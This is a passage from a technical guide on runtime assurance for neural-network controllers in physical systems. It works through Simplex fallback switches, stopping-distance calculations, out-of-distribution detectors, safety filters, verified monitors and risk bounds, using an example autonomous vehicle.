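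All of these methods measure how unusual an input is, not whether the output is dangerous. They may raise an alarm at a newly painted floor that the network handles well, and raise none when the network overlooks a pallet like thousands in its training data.

Each detector also needs a threshold. Researchers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but the vehicle's network processes 20 inputs a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every second on average.

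The team could require three alarms in a row, although waiting for two more cycles adds a metre of travel. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them to about nine an hour. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so a false alarm in one cycle makes another much more likely in the next, and the real reduction would be smaller.

The miss rate is harder to measure. Published miss rates for detectors in working control loops are scarce, and Nesti and colleagues left such detectors for later work. To show at 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than one dangerous input in a thousand, the team would have to test it on 3,000 independent dangerous inputs without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of input tested, so a detector that recognises fog and darkness may still miss a mirrored wall.

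A team that has measured how often the monitor errs can use those rates in the safety calculation. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes an approach by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor, with a miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a range of detection delays. These figures give a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period. The bound is reliable only if the rates are accurate, and the rates can change when the surroundings do.

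Grosvenor and colleagues accept a network's confidence score as useful evidence but not as an independent check. In conditions its training didn't cover, a network can produce a wrong output with high confidence, and the score is unreliable in the same conditions as the output. Earlier research they cite found that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when they matter most for the vehicle.

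A detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore works best as an early warning. When it raises an alarm, the vehicle can slow from 10 to 5 m/s, which cuts its stopping distance from 10 to 2.5 metres. A false alarm then delays the vehicle slightly, and if the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the vehicle still has its stopping-distance check.

### Failures shared by the network and the fallback

The stopping-distance check helps only if it still works when the network fails. A common-cause failure disables several parts at once, for example because they share a sensor or a power supply.

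Even a small overlap between the causes of dangerous outputs and the causes of monitor failure can undo most of the benefit of a fallback. The vehicle meets its limit of one collision in 100 million approaches only if the monitor and fallback catch all but one in a thousand dangerous outputs. If just 1% of the dangerous outputs have a cause that also disables the monitor, the rate rises to about one collision in 9 million approaches, 11 times the limit. Making the monitor better at catching the other 99% would hardly change that rate.

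Isolation can protect the rover's fallback controller from failures on the network's side, but not from errors in a sensor they share. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the fallback controller on one board under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own processor cores and memory, so a crash, an overload or a cyber-attack on the network's side should leave the fallback running. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs are up to date. But both sides use distances from the same LiDAR (a laser range sensor). If the LiDAR places a wall too far away, the network may drive the rover towards it without the monitor detecting a problem. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults but leave it out of their study.

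A hypervisor also can't help if the whole board loses power. A second board with its own supply would solve that problem but add weight and wiring. A simpler option for the vehicle is brakes that springs apply and electric power holds open. If the power fails, the vehicle stops without any software.

Extra copies of a component protect against random hardware faults but do little against design errors. Two identical networks that receive the same picture will overlook the same obstacle. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults shared by every identical copy of the software. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the parts differently so that they are less likely to fail together. In the vehicle, the network could use a camera while the monitor uses radar and a short conventional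 program.

Diversity makes shared failures less likely but does not rule them out. One knock to the front of the vehicle could move both sensors, and two teams that work from the same faulty specification can make the same mistake. A shared model of the plant is especially easy to overlook. If the network learned in a simulator that assumed braking of 5 m/s², and the engineers used the same figure for the fallback, both the network and the fallback will brake too late on a wet floor, where the vehicle slows less quickly. Using different sensors and processors does not prevent this, because both designs contain the wrong figure.

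Fault injection can find some of these dependencies if the team injects the fault at the shared source. For a LiDAR error, this means altering the data before they reach the network or the monitor. If the team alters only the network's copy, the monitor still receives correct distances, and the test makes the two look more independent than they are.

### The YFQ-42A crash

Parts of a system other than the learned component can also fail, as a crash in April 2026 illustrates. A YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter aircraft that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

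Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the aircraft's flight software, which handles the basics of flying. It is separate from the mission software, a kind of "AI pilot" that chooses manoeuvres from a human operator's basic directions.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design developed for this prototype. Neither General Atomics nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions a learned component in the autopilot or a formal proof of it, so the crash appears to be a failure of new conventional software, not of learned or verified software.

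The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, about eight months before the crash. The company's Predator line of uncrewed aircraft has logged more than 9 million flight hours in over 30 years. Errors in new software have had less time to show up, which is a reason to use old, well-tried software as the fallback, as the Boeing 777 does. A new fallback needs the same fault injection as the network, however simple its code looks.

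The same kind of error could affect the vehicle. Suppose its software calculates braking force from a weight setting of 1,600 kg when the loaded vehicle weighs 2,000 kg. The vehicle then brakes at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the same loss of braking as on a wet surface. If the fallback controller uses the same setting, its full braking is just as weak. The team should therefore inject a wrong weight into that setting and check whether the vehicle still stops in time.

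## Building the fallback and the switch

No matter how the network fails, the vehicle stays safe only if the fallback controller takes over while braking can still prevent a collision. The switch should therefore let a learned command through only if the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterward. Phan, Grosu and colleagues call such a command recoverable in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

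The fallback can be far less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, the vehicle's network may drive smoothly and stop exactly at a loading point, while the fallback only brakes.

### Why checking the present state is too late

At 10 m/s and 5 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle would hit it at 7.1 m/s even with full braking. A check of whether the vehicle is safe now would still pass, because it has not hit anything yet. Checking one cycle ahead for a collision does not help much either, because physical systems have inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

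The problem is worse for an artificial pancreas, another system that Phan and colleagues studied. Its fallback can only turn off the insulin pump, not remove insulin already in the patient's body, so blood sugar may still be normal when it is too late to prevent a dangerous low. The switch has to predict blood sugar with the pump off and hand control to the fallback while the predicted levels are all still within the safe range.

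For the vehicle, checking that the distance left exceeds the stopping distance of 10 metres is better, but it still triggers the brakes too late. If the vehicle passes the check with 10.01 metres left while the network requests full throttle, the brakes take hold 105 ms later, when the vehicle is travelling at 10.2 m/s with 8.95 metres left. It then hits the obstacle at 3.8 m/s.

### The switching distance

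The 105 ms start at the last sensor sample that the switch approved. The next sample comes 50 ms later, sensing takes 10 ms, the monitor and switch take 5 ms, and the brakes need 40 ms to build up force. If *T* is the total delay, the switch must act when the distance left is no more than

*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*)

This is the inequality from the stopping proof by Quesel and colleagues, with the whole delay in place of one control cycle. At 10 m/s it gives 10 + 1.4 × (0.011 + 1.05) = 11.49 metres. At that speed and full throttle, the vehicle's spare distance shrinks by 14 metres per second, 10 because it is moving closer to the obstacle and 4 because gaining speed lengthens its stopping distance.

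| What the switch allows for | Delay | Switching distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 ms | 10.00 m |
| A normal cycle | 105 ms | 11.49 m |
| Waiting for the network's output | 130 ms | 11.84 m |
| One missed check | 155 ms | 12.20 m |

The normal cycle excludes the network's 25 ms of inference because the monitor assumes the worst command the network could send, full throttle. The monitor needs only the speed and distance, so it can finish while the network is still running. The fallback path should never wait for the learned component, because if it did, a network that hangs would also delay the braking meant to protect against it. The earlier figure of 11.8 metres included the wait for the network.

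If the engineers choose 11.49 metres and the monitor misses one check, the vehicle can hit the obstacle at 2.7 m/s. They can switch at 12.20 metres instead, or add a hardware timer that applies the brakes as soon as a check is overdue. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 10 centimetres, they also need to add 10 centimetres to the switching distance.

### Computing the recoverable region

The vehicle's recoverable region can be written as one formula because its fallback does only one thing. For most machines, engineers have to compute the region. They can use a Lyapunov function to find a recoverable region, but it is often much smaller than the true one.

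Maderbacher and colleagues use reachability analysis instead. They start from a set of ordinary states and compute every state the machine could enter under the fallback controller, until a further step adds no new states. If the resulting set contains no unsafe state, the fallback can keep the machine inside it indefinitely. Because reachability analysis overestimates where the machine can go, the region it proves safe is too small, and the switch intervenes needlessly.

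Their remedy is to enlarge the region when the learned controller tries to leave it. In a simulated racing car, computing the first region took about 20 minutes, trying to extend it took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 ms. Even the ordinary check would exceed the vehicle's 5 ms limit for the monitor and switch. The vehicle's team could still record the states that caused interventions and try to add them to the region offline.

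The delivery robot described earlier uses regions that Jäger and colleagues computed in advance for different path curvatures. While driving, the switch combines the regions for the curvatures ahead, keeping only the states from which the fallback could recover on every one of those curvatures. In 81,749 cycles on the real robot, a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most. That maximum would just fit the vehicle's time budget, although the test doesn't rule out slower decisions.

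The robot also has two fallback controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one recovers sooner. In the ideal simulation, using both let the main controller stray 0.44 metres on average before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each was used alone. The gain was small, and on the real robot, using both required predicting further ahead. Ten cycles was enough with either fallback alone, but with both, the robot sometimes exceeded its one-metre limit, by up to 11 centimetres. Predicting fifteen cycles ahead kept it within the limit in every test.

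### Designs with a verified fallback

The designs differ in what engineers must have ready beforehand and in what happens when a command fails the check.

| Design | Needed beforehand | When a command fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | A verified fallback and its recoverable region | The fallback takes over |
| Barrier-based Simplex | A verified fallback, a barrier certificate and the equations of motion | The fallback takes over |
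| Neural Simplex | A verified fallback, its region and a simulator | The fallback takes over while the network retrains |
| Black-Box Simplex | A correct checker, an accurate model and one safe starting plan | The system follows the last plan that passed |
| Safety filter | A safety condition and a fast way to find an allowed command | The filter changes or replaces the command |
| Certified control | A verified checker and sensors that sign their data | The checker blocks the command or substitutes a safer one |

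Maderbacher et al. and Jäger et al. both build on classic Simplex. Barrier-based Simplex reduces the computation needed for the check. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback can keep positive once it is positive. For the vehicle, the distance left minus the stopping distance could serve as the barrier certificate.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) estimate the barrier function's value one cycle ahead from its current rates of change. The fallback takes over if this estimate minus its largest possible error is zero or less, or if the state could leave the range in which the error bound holds.

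They tried this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target. To test whether the switch acted too early, they replaced the neural network with a controller that pushed the voltage up. The switch acted after 127.4 cycles on average, and the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. An attack algorithm tried 100,000 starting states and found between five and eight in each set-up where small changes to the neural network's input led to a violation. The switch prevented all of them.

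Neural Simplex adds retraining while the fallback is in control. The network keeps running in shadow operation, a simulation computes what each of its commands would have done, and the training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover among obstacles. In 1,000 runs without a fallback, the original network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The improvement wasn't steady, though, and after 20,000 updates the network's average score was slightly worse than at the start.

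Retraining in service also means that the network in control is no longer the one that was tested. The FAA wants to approve only networks that do not change in service, so this part of the design would be hard to certify for aircraft. A team could instead collect the examples in service, retrain the network offline and test it again as a new component.

### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

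Black-Box Simplex does not need a verified fallback, and the fallback can even be a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues divide each cycle into four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback makes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
3. A checker simulates the whole plan. If there is uncertainty about the state or the motion, it computes all the states that the plan could lead to.
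4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and sends its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system continues with the plan already in storage.

A bad plan therefore does no harm if the checker and its model are correct. For the vehicle, each plan could be the network's command for one cycle, followed by full braking to a stop.

The researchers simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used other researchers' neural networks, which were designed to keep two aircraft apart. On their own, these networks let two aircraft in a group of three pass within 175 feet of each other. With the plan check, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. The check also worked for 15 aircraft, with 240 state variables.

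With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, which was more than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they strayed much less from their direct routes.

The difficulty is finishing the check in time. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the system chose new commands only every two seconds. For seven simulated ground robots with simpler motion, computing all reachable states took about 2 ms, which would be fast enough for the vehicle. If checks regularly fail to finish in time, the system stays safe but mostly follows old plans.

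### Filters that alter the command

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command completely, even when a small change would be enough. A safety filter can make a smaller change. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes such a filter as a mechanism that monitors the system and modifies intended actions when it detects a risk. Some filters replace the command, while others look for the nearest command that meets the safety condition.

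Suppose sensing, computing and braking added no delay to the 50 ms control cycle, so the switching distance at 10 m/s was 10.70 metres. If the network commanded an acceleration of 2 m/s² with 10.6 metres left, a Simplex switch would brake fully. A minimal filter would reduce the acceleration to just under 1 m/s², because the vehicle could still stop in time after one cycle at that rate. With 10 metres left, only full braking would be acceptable.

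*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned filter of this kind on a real car, with a human driver racing around an oval track. On the straights, the car followed the driver's steering and throttle. Near the edge of the track, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, and the car stayed on the track.

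A filter that changes each command as little as possible must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Jäger and colleagues warn that for some machines the worst-case execution time is hard to bound, and that the solver may find no acceptable command. Small fluctuations near the boundary can also turn the correction on and off repeatedly, which wears out the actuators. A team that uses such a filter in the vehicle should therefore keep full braking as the fallback for when the solver fails or runs late.

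When the safe region is too complicated for a formula, a neural network can approximate it. *ConDR* (2026) learns a deliberately conservative approximation and reports the lowest collision rates among the methods it compared, without more frequent interventions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the switching threshold according to the filter's recent prediction errors. Its guarantee limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run, but it cannot rule out a mistake on a particular approach. A learned filter could therefore supplement the vehicle's stopping-distance check but should not replace it.

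How the network learns to work with a filter also matters. *FAITH* (2026) found that task performance fell when the network trained without the filter, because it never adapted to the corrections. But a network that learns only from corrections can still propose unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum while a fallback replaced every unrecoverable command, and used only the replacements as training examples. Without the fallback, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands during training proposed none. Training with both the filter and the penalty seems best.

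### Making the learned side supply evidence

All these designs need a reliable estimate of the system's state. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that perception in self-driving cars is more complicated and error-prone than control. A monitor with its own perception should be simple enough to verify, avoid needless braking and still catch real dangers, but they doubt that a conventional monitor can meet all three requirements.

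In snow, for example, a monitor that treats snowflakes as obstacles brakes all the time, while one that ignores small groups of laser reflections may miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes complex software that is hard to verify.

In certified control, the learned component does the difficult interpretation and sends each command with supporting evidence, called a certificate. The certificate contains readings that the sensor has signed electronically, so the learned component can select readings but not alter them. A small checker lets a car drive on only if every selected laser point is beyond the stopping distance, the points cover the whole lane, and the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle above a given size.

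The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The controller left the confetti out of its certificate, and the checker let the car continue. When the researchers made the controller wrongly leave out thin obstacles too, the evidence had gaps and the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand, while the controller and its libraries had 2,162.

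The checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may accept a certificate when a tall object is thin enough to fit between the laser points. A controller bug can also stop the car on a clear road. An end-to-end network that turns images directly into commands may be unable to supply suitable evidence.

This design also has to wait for the learned component. If the vehicle's certificate is due with the network's output, 35 ms into the cycle, the switching distance rises by 36 centimetres to 11.84 metres. That increase seems reasonable if the alternative is to trust a neural network's distance estimate. The checker must still trigger braking if the certificate is missing.

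*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also works on perception, but lets the learned and safety components cooperate more closely.

### Returning authority to the network

In early Simplex systems, a component that failed the check stayed disabled until a person enabled it again. This is safe, but after a single false alarm the operator loses the benefit of the network for the rest of the journey. A system that re-enables the network automatically needs a stricter condition for doing so than for disabling it, because otherwise control can keep switching back and forth between the two controllers.

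Suppose the vehicle coasts at 10 m/s until the fallback takes over at 11.48 metres. Once the vehicle has slowed to about 6.2 m/s, it passes the original check again. If the network then regains control and lets the vehicle coast, the fallback has to brake again one cycle later.

The team could instead return authority to the network only when the vehicle could run at full throttle for five more cycles before the switch had to act. This adds 250 ms to *T*. On the same approach, the vehicle would brake to about 1.5 m/s before the network regained control, with 1.2 metres left.

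Phan and colleagues use a similar rule for their rover. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains authority only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For other systems, they simulate the network's next few commands and return authority to it only if none would trigger the switch.

A stricter condition for returning control keeps the fallback in charge for longer. When Damare and colleagues required four intervention-free cycles instead of two, the fallback's average turn in one set-up grew from 7 to 16 cycles. The extra margin is not always useful, though. Jäger and colleagues tried three return thresholds in simulation and found no systematic difference, probably because the robot was already far from the switching boundary when it met any of them.

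In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) studied two-way switching between a neural network and a human operator on a pair of robot arms. They scored the network's proposed movements by their similarity to successful demonstrations. The operator took over after two consecutive scores in the worst 5% of those from held-out demonstrations. To regain control, the network needed two consecutive scores outside the worst 30%.

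The new monitor made every switch correctly, in both directions, in ten runs in which the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres, and it raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs. An older monitor with one threshold for both directions raised false alarms in nine of ten undisturbed runs and could take authority away again straight after returning it. But with only ten undisturbed runs, the new monitor's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

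For the vehicle, waiting for two results makes sense only when returning authority to the network, and the same is true of the minimum period that keeps switching stable. Tang and Zhi's monitor checks the network five times a second, so waiting for a second result before switching to the fallback would take another 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle would travel two metres.

The commands need a smooth transition. A jump from full braking to full throttle changes the requested acceleration by 7 m/s² in one cycle and could shift the load. Limiting the increase to 1 m/s² per cycle spreads the change over 0.35 seconds. The switch should not apply this limit when the fallback starts to brake. A controller that adds up past errors also needs a reset before it regains authority, or its first command may respond to errors that built up while another controller was acting. Tang and Zhi solved a similar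 problem by moving the operator's control arms in step with the robot, so the operator could take over without repositioning them.

Blending the two controllers' commands would also be smooth, but it makes safety harder to prove. Averaging full throttle and full braking, for example, gives gentle braking at 1.5 m/s², which would not stop the vehicle in time. Jäger and colleagues add that the two controllers' commands can cancel each other out, and that a blend that is proven safe may have to involve the fallback earlier than necessary.

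### Whether a cautious switch wastes the network

Each safety margin reduces the network's authority. If the fallback acts too often, the operator pays for a learned component but gets little more than the old software's performance. Measured intervention rates suggest that how often the fallback acts depends mainly on how well the network has learned to stay inside the recoverable region.

| System | How often the fallback acted |
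|---|---|
| Solar inverter, simulated (Damare and colleagues) | 0 of 100 runs |
| Rover, simulated (Phan and colleagues) | 456 of 10,000 runs |
| Racing car, simulated (Maderbacher and colleagues) | 123 to 268 times in 15,000 cycles |
| Delivery robot, real (Jäger and colleagues) | About once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds |
| Under-trained insulin controller, simulated (Phan and colleagues) | 250 of the first 400 runs |

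These rates are not directly comparable, because some count runs and others count individual interventions. The robot's figure comes from only three runs and leaves out interventions at the start and end of the route. Still, the solar inverter clearly benefited from learning. Its neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the fallback, and the switch never had to intervene.

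The objection is stronger when the network's goal pushes it towards the boundary. Maderbacher and colleagues tried a controller that kept adding water to two connected tanks. The tanks were soon nearly full, and authority then passed rapidly back and forth. Better training towards the same goal would not have helped much, because the goal conflicted with the safety limit.

How much the switch restricts the vehicle depends on how the network brakes. A network that brakes at 4 m/s², with a target stopping point 25 centimetres before the obstacle, never triggers the switch. One that brakes fully at the last moment has to start braking 1.49 metres earlier than it would without the switch, though few operators would mind losing the option to brake that late.

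A filter can reduce intervention further by accounting for the corrections a command is likely to require later, as well as the immediate one. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, the filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) intervened about half as much as a conventional filter, though the paper's theory does not guarantee an improvement in every case.

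If the vehicle's switch acts often, the team should find out whether the network brakes late or the margin is larger than it needs to be. The team should not just lower the switching distance, because the delays and the brakes determine it. Faster hardware can shorten it safely. For example, brakes that respond in 20 ms instead of 40 ms would reduce it by 29 centimetres.

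## What a verified runtime monitor guarantees

At 10 m/s, the vehicle's switch brakes when the distance left falls to 11.49 metres. A program this small is realistic to verify, but the phrase "verified monitor" can refer to three separate claims:

- The code does what its specification requires.
- A system that follows the specification stays safe in a mathematical model.
- The real system behaves like the model.

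Each claim can fail while the others hold. If the specification ignores the braking delay and sets the switching distance at 10 metres, the vehicle can hit the obstacle even if the code is flawless. With a switching distance of 11.49 metres, the vehicle in the model always stops in time. But on a real wet floor, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a vehicle coasting at 10 m/s still hits the obstacle at 4.1 m/s.

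Before the vehicle moves, engineers can prove the claims about the code and the specification, but not that the vehicle will match its model, because brakes wear out and floors get wet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists the fidelity of such models among the open research challenges.

### From a model to machine code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes the first automatic tool that carries a safety proof from a physical model to the machine code on the controller. The engineer first proves a model safe in KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover used for the stop-sign example. The tool then generates a small program, the sandbox, which checks every command from an untrusted controller and replaces any that the model does not allow with a fallback. A verified compiler turns the sandbox into machine code. Separate proofs show that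 each translation preserves the safety result.

One of these translations replaces the model's exact real numbers, which a computer can't store, with ranges between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox uses the fallback if the result is unknown. For example, if the speed range is 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, the switching distance is between 11.27 and 11.70 metres. With 11.5 metres left, the result is unknown, so the vehicle brakes.

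The proof assumes that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory, that a hand-written parser and the arithmetic solvers are correct, and that the sensor readings are exact. The program can also stop if it runs out of memory, and a late cycle triggers an alarm only after the delay has happened, so the vehicle would still need the hardware timer for overdue checks.

The researchers tested the sandbox on a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle from 75 centimetres away. A deliberately faulty controller accelerated the robot to 25 cm/s near the obstacle. The sandbox took control when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. However, the robot's laser sensor typically detects only about 94% of obstacles, and its readings can be off by 3 centimetres. A safety margin can compensate for the 3-centimetre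 error, but not for an obstacle that the sensor misses.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents the method that VeriPhy uses to detect when a machine stops behaving like its model. In every cycle, a monitor checks whether the model allows the step from the previous state to the current one. If the vehicle starts in an approved state and the model allows every step so far, the steps together form a possible run of the model. The proof done in advance shows that every such run is safe, so the vehicle's current state is safe.

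The method produces three monitors that work at different points in the cycle. The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the actuators. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the machine responded as the model predicted. The prediction monitor checks whether the command could lead to an unsafe state before the next cycle if the machine deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

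KeYmaera X derives these checks from the model by proof. It starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one, and simplifies it until only arithmetic on the measured values remains. This is done in advance, so the controller only has to insert numbers into the resulting formula. Deriving the formula by hand can introduce errors. For example, because the model sets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle, an engineer might write a check that the clock is zero at the end, even though a whole cycle has passed.

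The model predicts that full braking reduces the vehicle's speed by 25 cm/s in each 50-millisecond cycle. On the wet floor, the speed falls by only 20 cm/s. If each speed reading can be off by 2 cm/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 4 cm/s, so the monitor has to tolerate that much. The shortfall of 5 cm/s is just large enough to detect.

If a wet floor limits braking to 4 m/s², the alarm comes too late to help. The limit has no effect on gentle braking, so the mismatch appears only once the vehicle needs its full braking force, when the fallback is already braking as hard as it can. A wrong weight setting, like the one that cut the vehicle's braking by a fifth, is easier to catch because it weakens gentle braking too. After half a second of gentle braking at 2 m/s², the speed is 20 cm/s higher than predicted, so the monitor can raise an alarm long before an emergency.

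To keep the vehicle safe on the wet floor, the engineers have to allow for weaker braking in advance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer give monitors for a car that must stop before an obstacle while an unknown disturbance changes its acceleration. If the disturbance can be up to 1 m/s², the vehicle could accelerate at 3 m/s² instead of 2 and brake at 4 instead of 5. With the same 105-millisecond delay, their formula gives a switching distance of 14.37 metres. Allowing for the disturbance therefore moves the switch almost three metres farther from the obstacle on every approach, including those on dry floors.

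Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety unless the difference between the real machine and the model is limited. Sensor readings don't show what happens between samples, so the guarantee for those moments depends on the same limit. If the prediction monitor passed in the previous cycle, the machine is still safe when the model monitor first raises an alarm, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after the alarm.

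The designs differ in how they respond to such an alarm. VeriPhy hands control to the user's own emergency code, which has no proof. In Fulton and Platzer's design, a learning algorithm may choose only approved actions while the model fits, but any action once it does not. A refined version rewards the algorithm for bringing the machine back into agreement with the model, and in experiments this quickly returned the machine to states covered by the proof. This approach suits a robot learning to handle unfamiliar conditions, but for a vehicle near an obstacle, full braking is the better response, even without a guarantee.

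### A guarantee that survives a new network

Developers may retrain a network many times, and repeating the whole safety argument each time would be impractical, so the argument should ideally depend only on the monitor, the fallback and the switch. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves when this is possible and shows that one common way of checking commands does not make the argument independent of the network.

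That method tests each proposed command separately. Suppose the test wrongly accepts an unrecoverable command 5% of the time. Many learned planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else. If the vehicle is so close to the obstacle that every proposal is unrecoverable, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious, because simply trying again is enough.

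The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test errs on either every proposal or none, the chance of at least one error stays at 5% however many times the planner tries. If the errors never coincide, that chance reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A team that doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the worst case, in which they never coincide.

The remedy is for the monitor to approve a whole set of commands at once. The probability that matters is then the chance that the set contains any unrecoverable command. There must also be no bypass: the fallback takes over if the network's command is outside the set, and the network has no other route to the actuators. Under these conditions, for a run of *T* decisions,

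probability of a safety violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₜ* + η

where the sum runs over all *T* decisions. Each α is an upper bound on the chance that the approved set is wrong at that decision, whatever happened before. The last term, η, is the design-time risk, meaning the chance that the safety argument for the fallback and the model fails. The network does not appear in the formula, so developers can replace it, even during a run, without changing the bound.

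An unrecoverable command can reach the actuators only if the approved set wrongly includes it. If the set does include one, the worst possible network will choose it. The highest chance that any network can get such a command through therefore equals the chance that the set is wrong. Over a whole run, a violation requires at least one wrong set or a failure of the design-time argument, so the chance of a violation is at most the sum of the chances that each set is wrong, plus the chance that the design-time argument fails.

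The bound can be pessimistic because an unrecoverable command does not always cause a collision. The obstacle might move away, or the network might brake in the next cycle. A vehicle could therefore avoid collisions even if some approved sets were unsound, but approving only sound sets is necessary to keep out unrecoverable commands whatever the network does.

The vehicle's stopping-distance check already works this way. Its result depends only on speed and distance, so it approves either every acceleration the network may request or none. Even if the network proposed a hundred commands per cycle, a bad one would be no more likely to get through.

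Later changes to the software can easily introduce a bypass. If a developer speeds up the monitor by skipping the check when the network's confidence score is high, an overconfident network can send any command. Using the network's suggestions to narrow the approved set would be harmless, because removing commands cannot add an unsafe one. The theorem also assumes a single checkpoint in front of the actuators. If the vehicle had separate monitors for steering and braking, the engineers would have to work out the risks again.

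### How small the risk per decision must be

At 20 decisions a second, the vehicle makes 72,000 decisions an hour. To keep the summed risk below 1 in 1,000 for an hour, the average risk per decision can be at most

0.001 / 72,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about 1.4 in 100 million, and the design-time risk comes on top of that. A team that wanted to demonstrate this figure by testing would need about 216 million independent decisions without an error, or 3,000 hours of driving.

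The vehicle's actual requirement is far stricter: one collision in 10 million hours. Meeting it with this bound alone would allow only about 1.4 errors per trillion decisions. The earlier requirement, that the monitor miss no more than one dangerous output in a thousand, was much easier to meet because it relied on the network rarely producing dangerous outputs. That calculation has to be repeated for every new network, and it assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently. The bound from Wan and colleagues requires neither the recalculation nor the assumption, but it doesn't improve when the network is better.

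A statistical test of commands is unlikely to achieve an error rate as low as one in a trillion, so Wan and colleagues recommend making the approval step deterministic. The monitor estimates a range of possible states, then approves only commands that are recoverable from every state in that range. If the calculation is exact, the monitor can approve an unrecoverable command only when the true state lies outside the range. The bound becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state lies outside the range at any time during the run.

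All the remaining statistical risk is then in the sensing, where it is easy to underestimate. If the ranges for speed and distance each contain the true value 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, both ranges are correct only about 90% of the time. With 13 such quantities, all the ranges are correct only 51% of the time. Each range also has to be correct for the whole run. At 20 cycles per second, a range that is correct in 99.9% of cycles would still be wrong 72 times an hour.

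A handover can also invalidate the limits assumed for sensor error. The theorem needs limits that hold whichever controller is driving, but engineers often calibrate them on data from one controller. For example, they may have measured the range sensor's errors while the old software braked gently. If the network brakes harder, the front of the vehicle dips, the sensor points at the floor, and the errors may be larger than any in the calibration data. The team should measure them again under the most abrupt commands that the monitor allows.

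### When two states look the same

Even a perfect calculation can't make up for information missing from the sensor readings. Suppose a glass door sometimes closes across the vehicle's path, and most of the sensor's laser light passes through it. The readings are similar whether the door is open or closed, but the vehicle has to brake if it is closed and should drive on if it is open.

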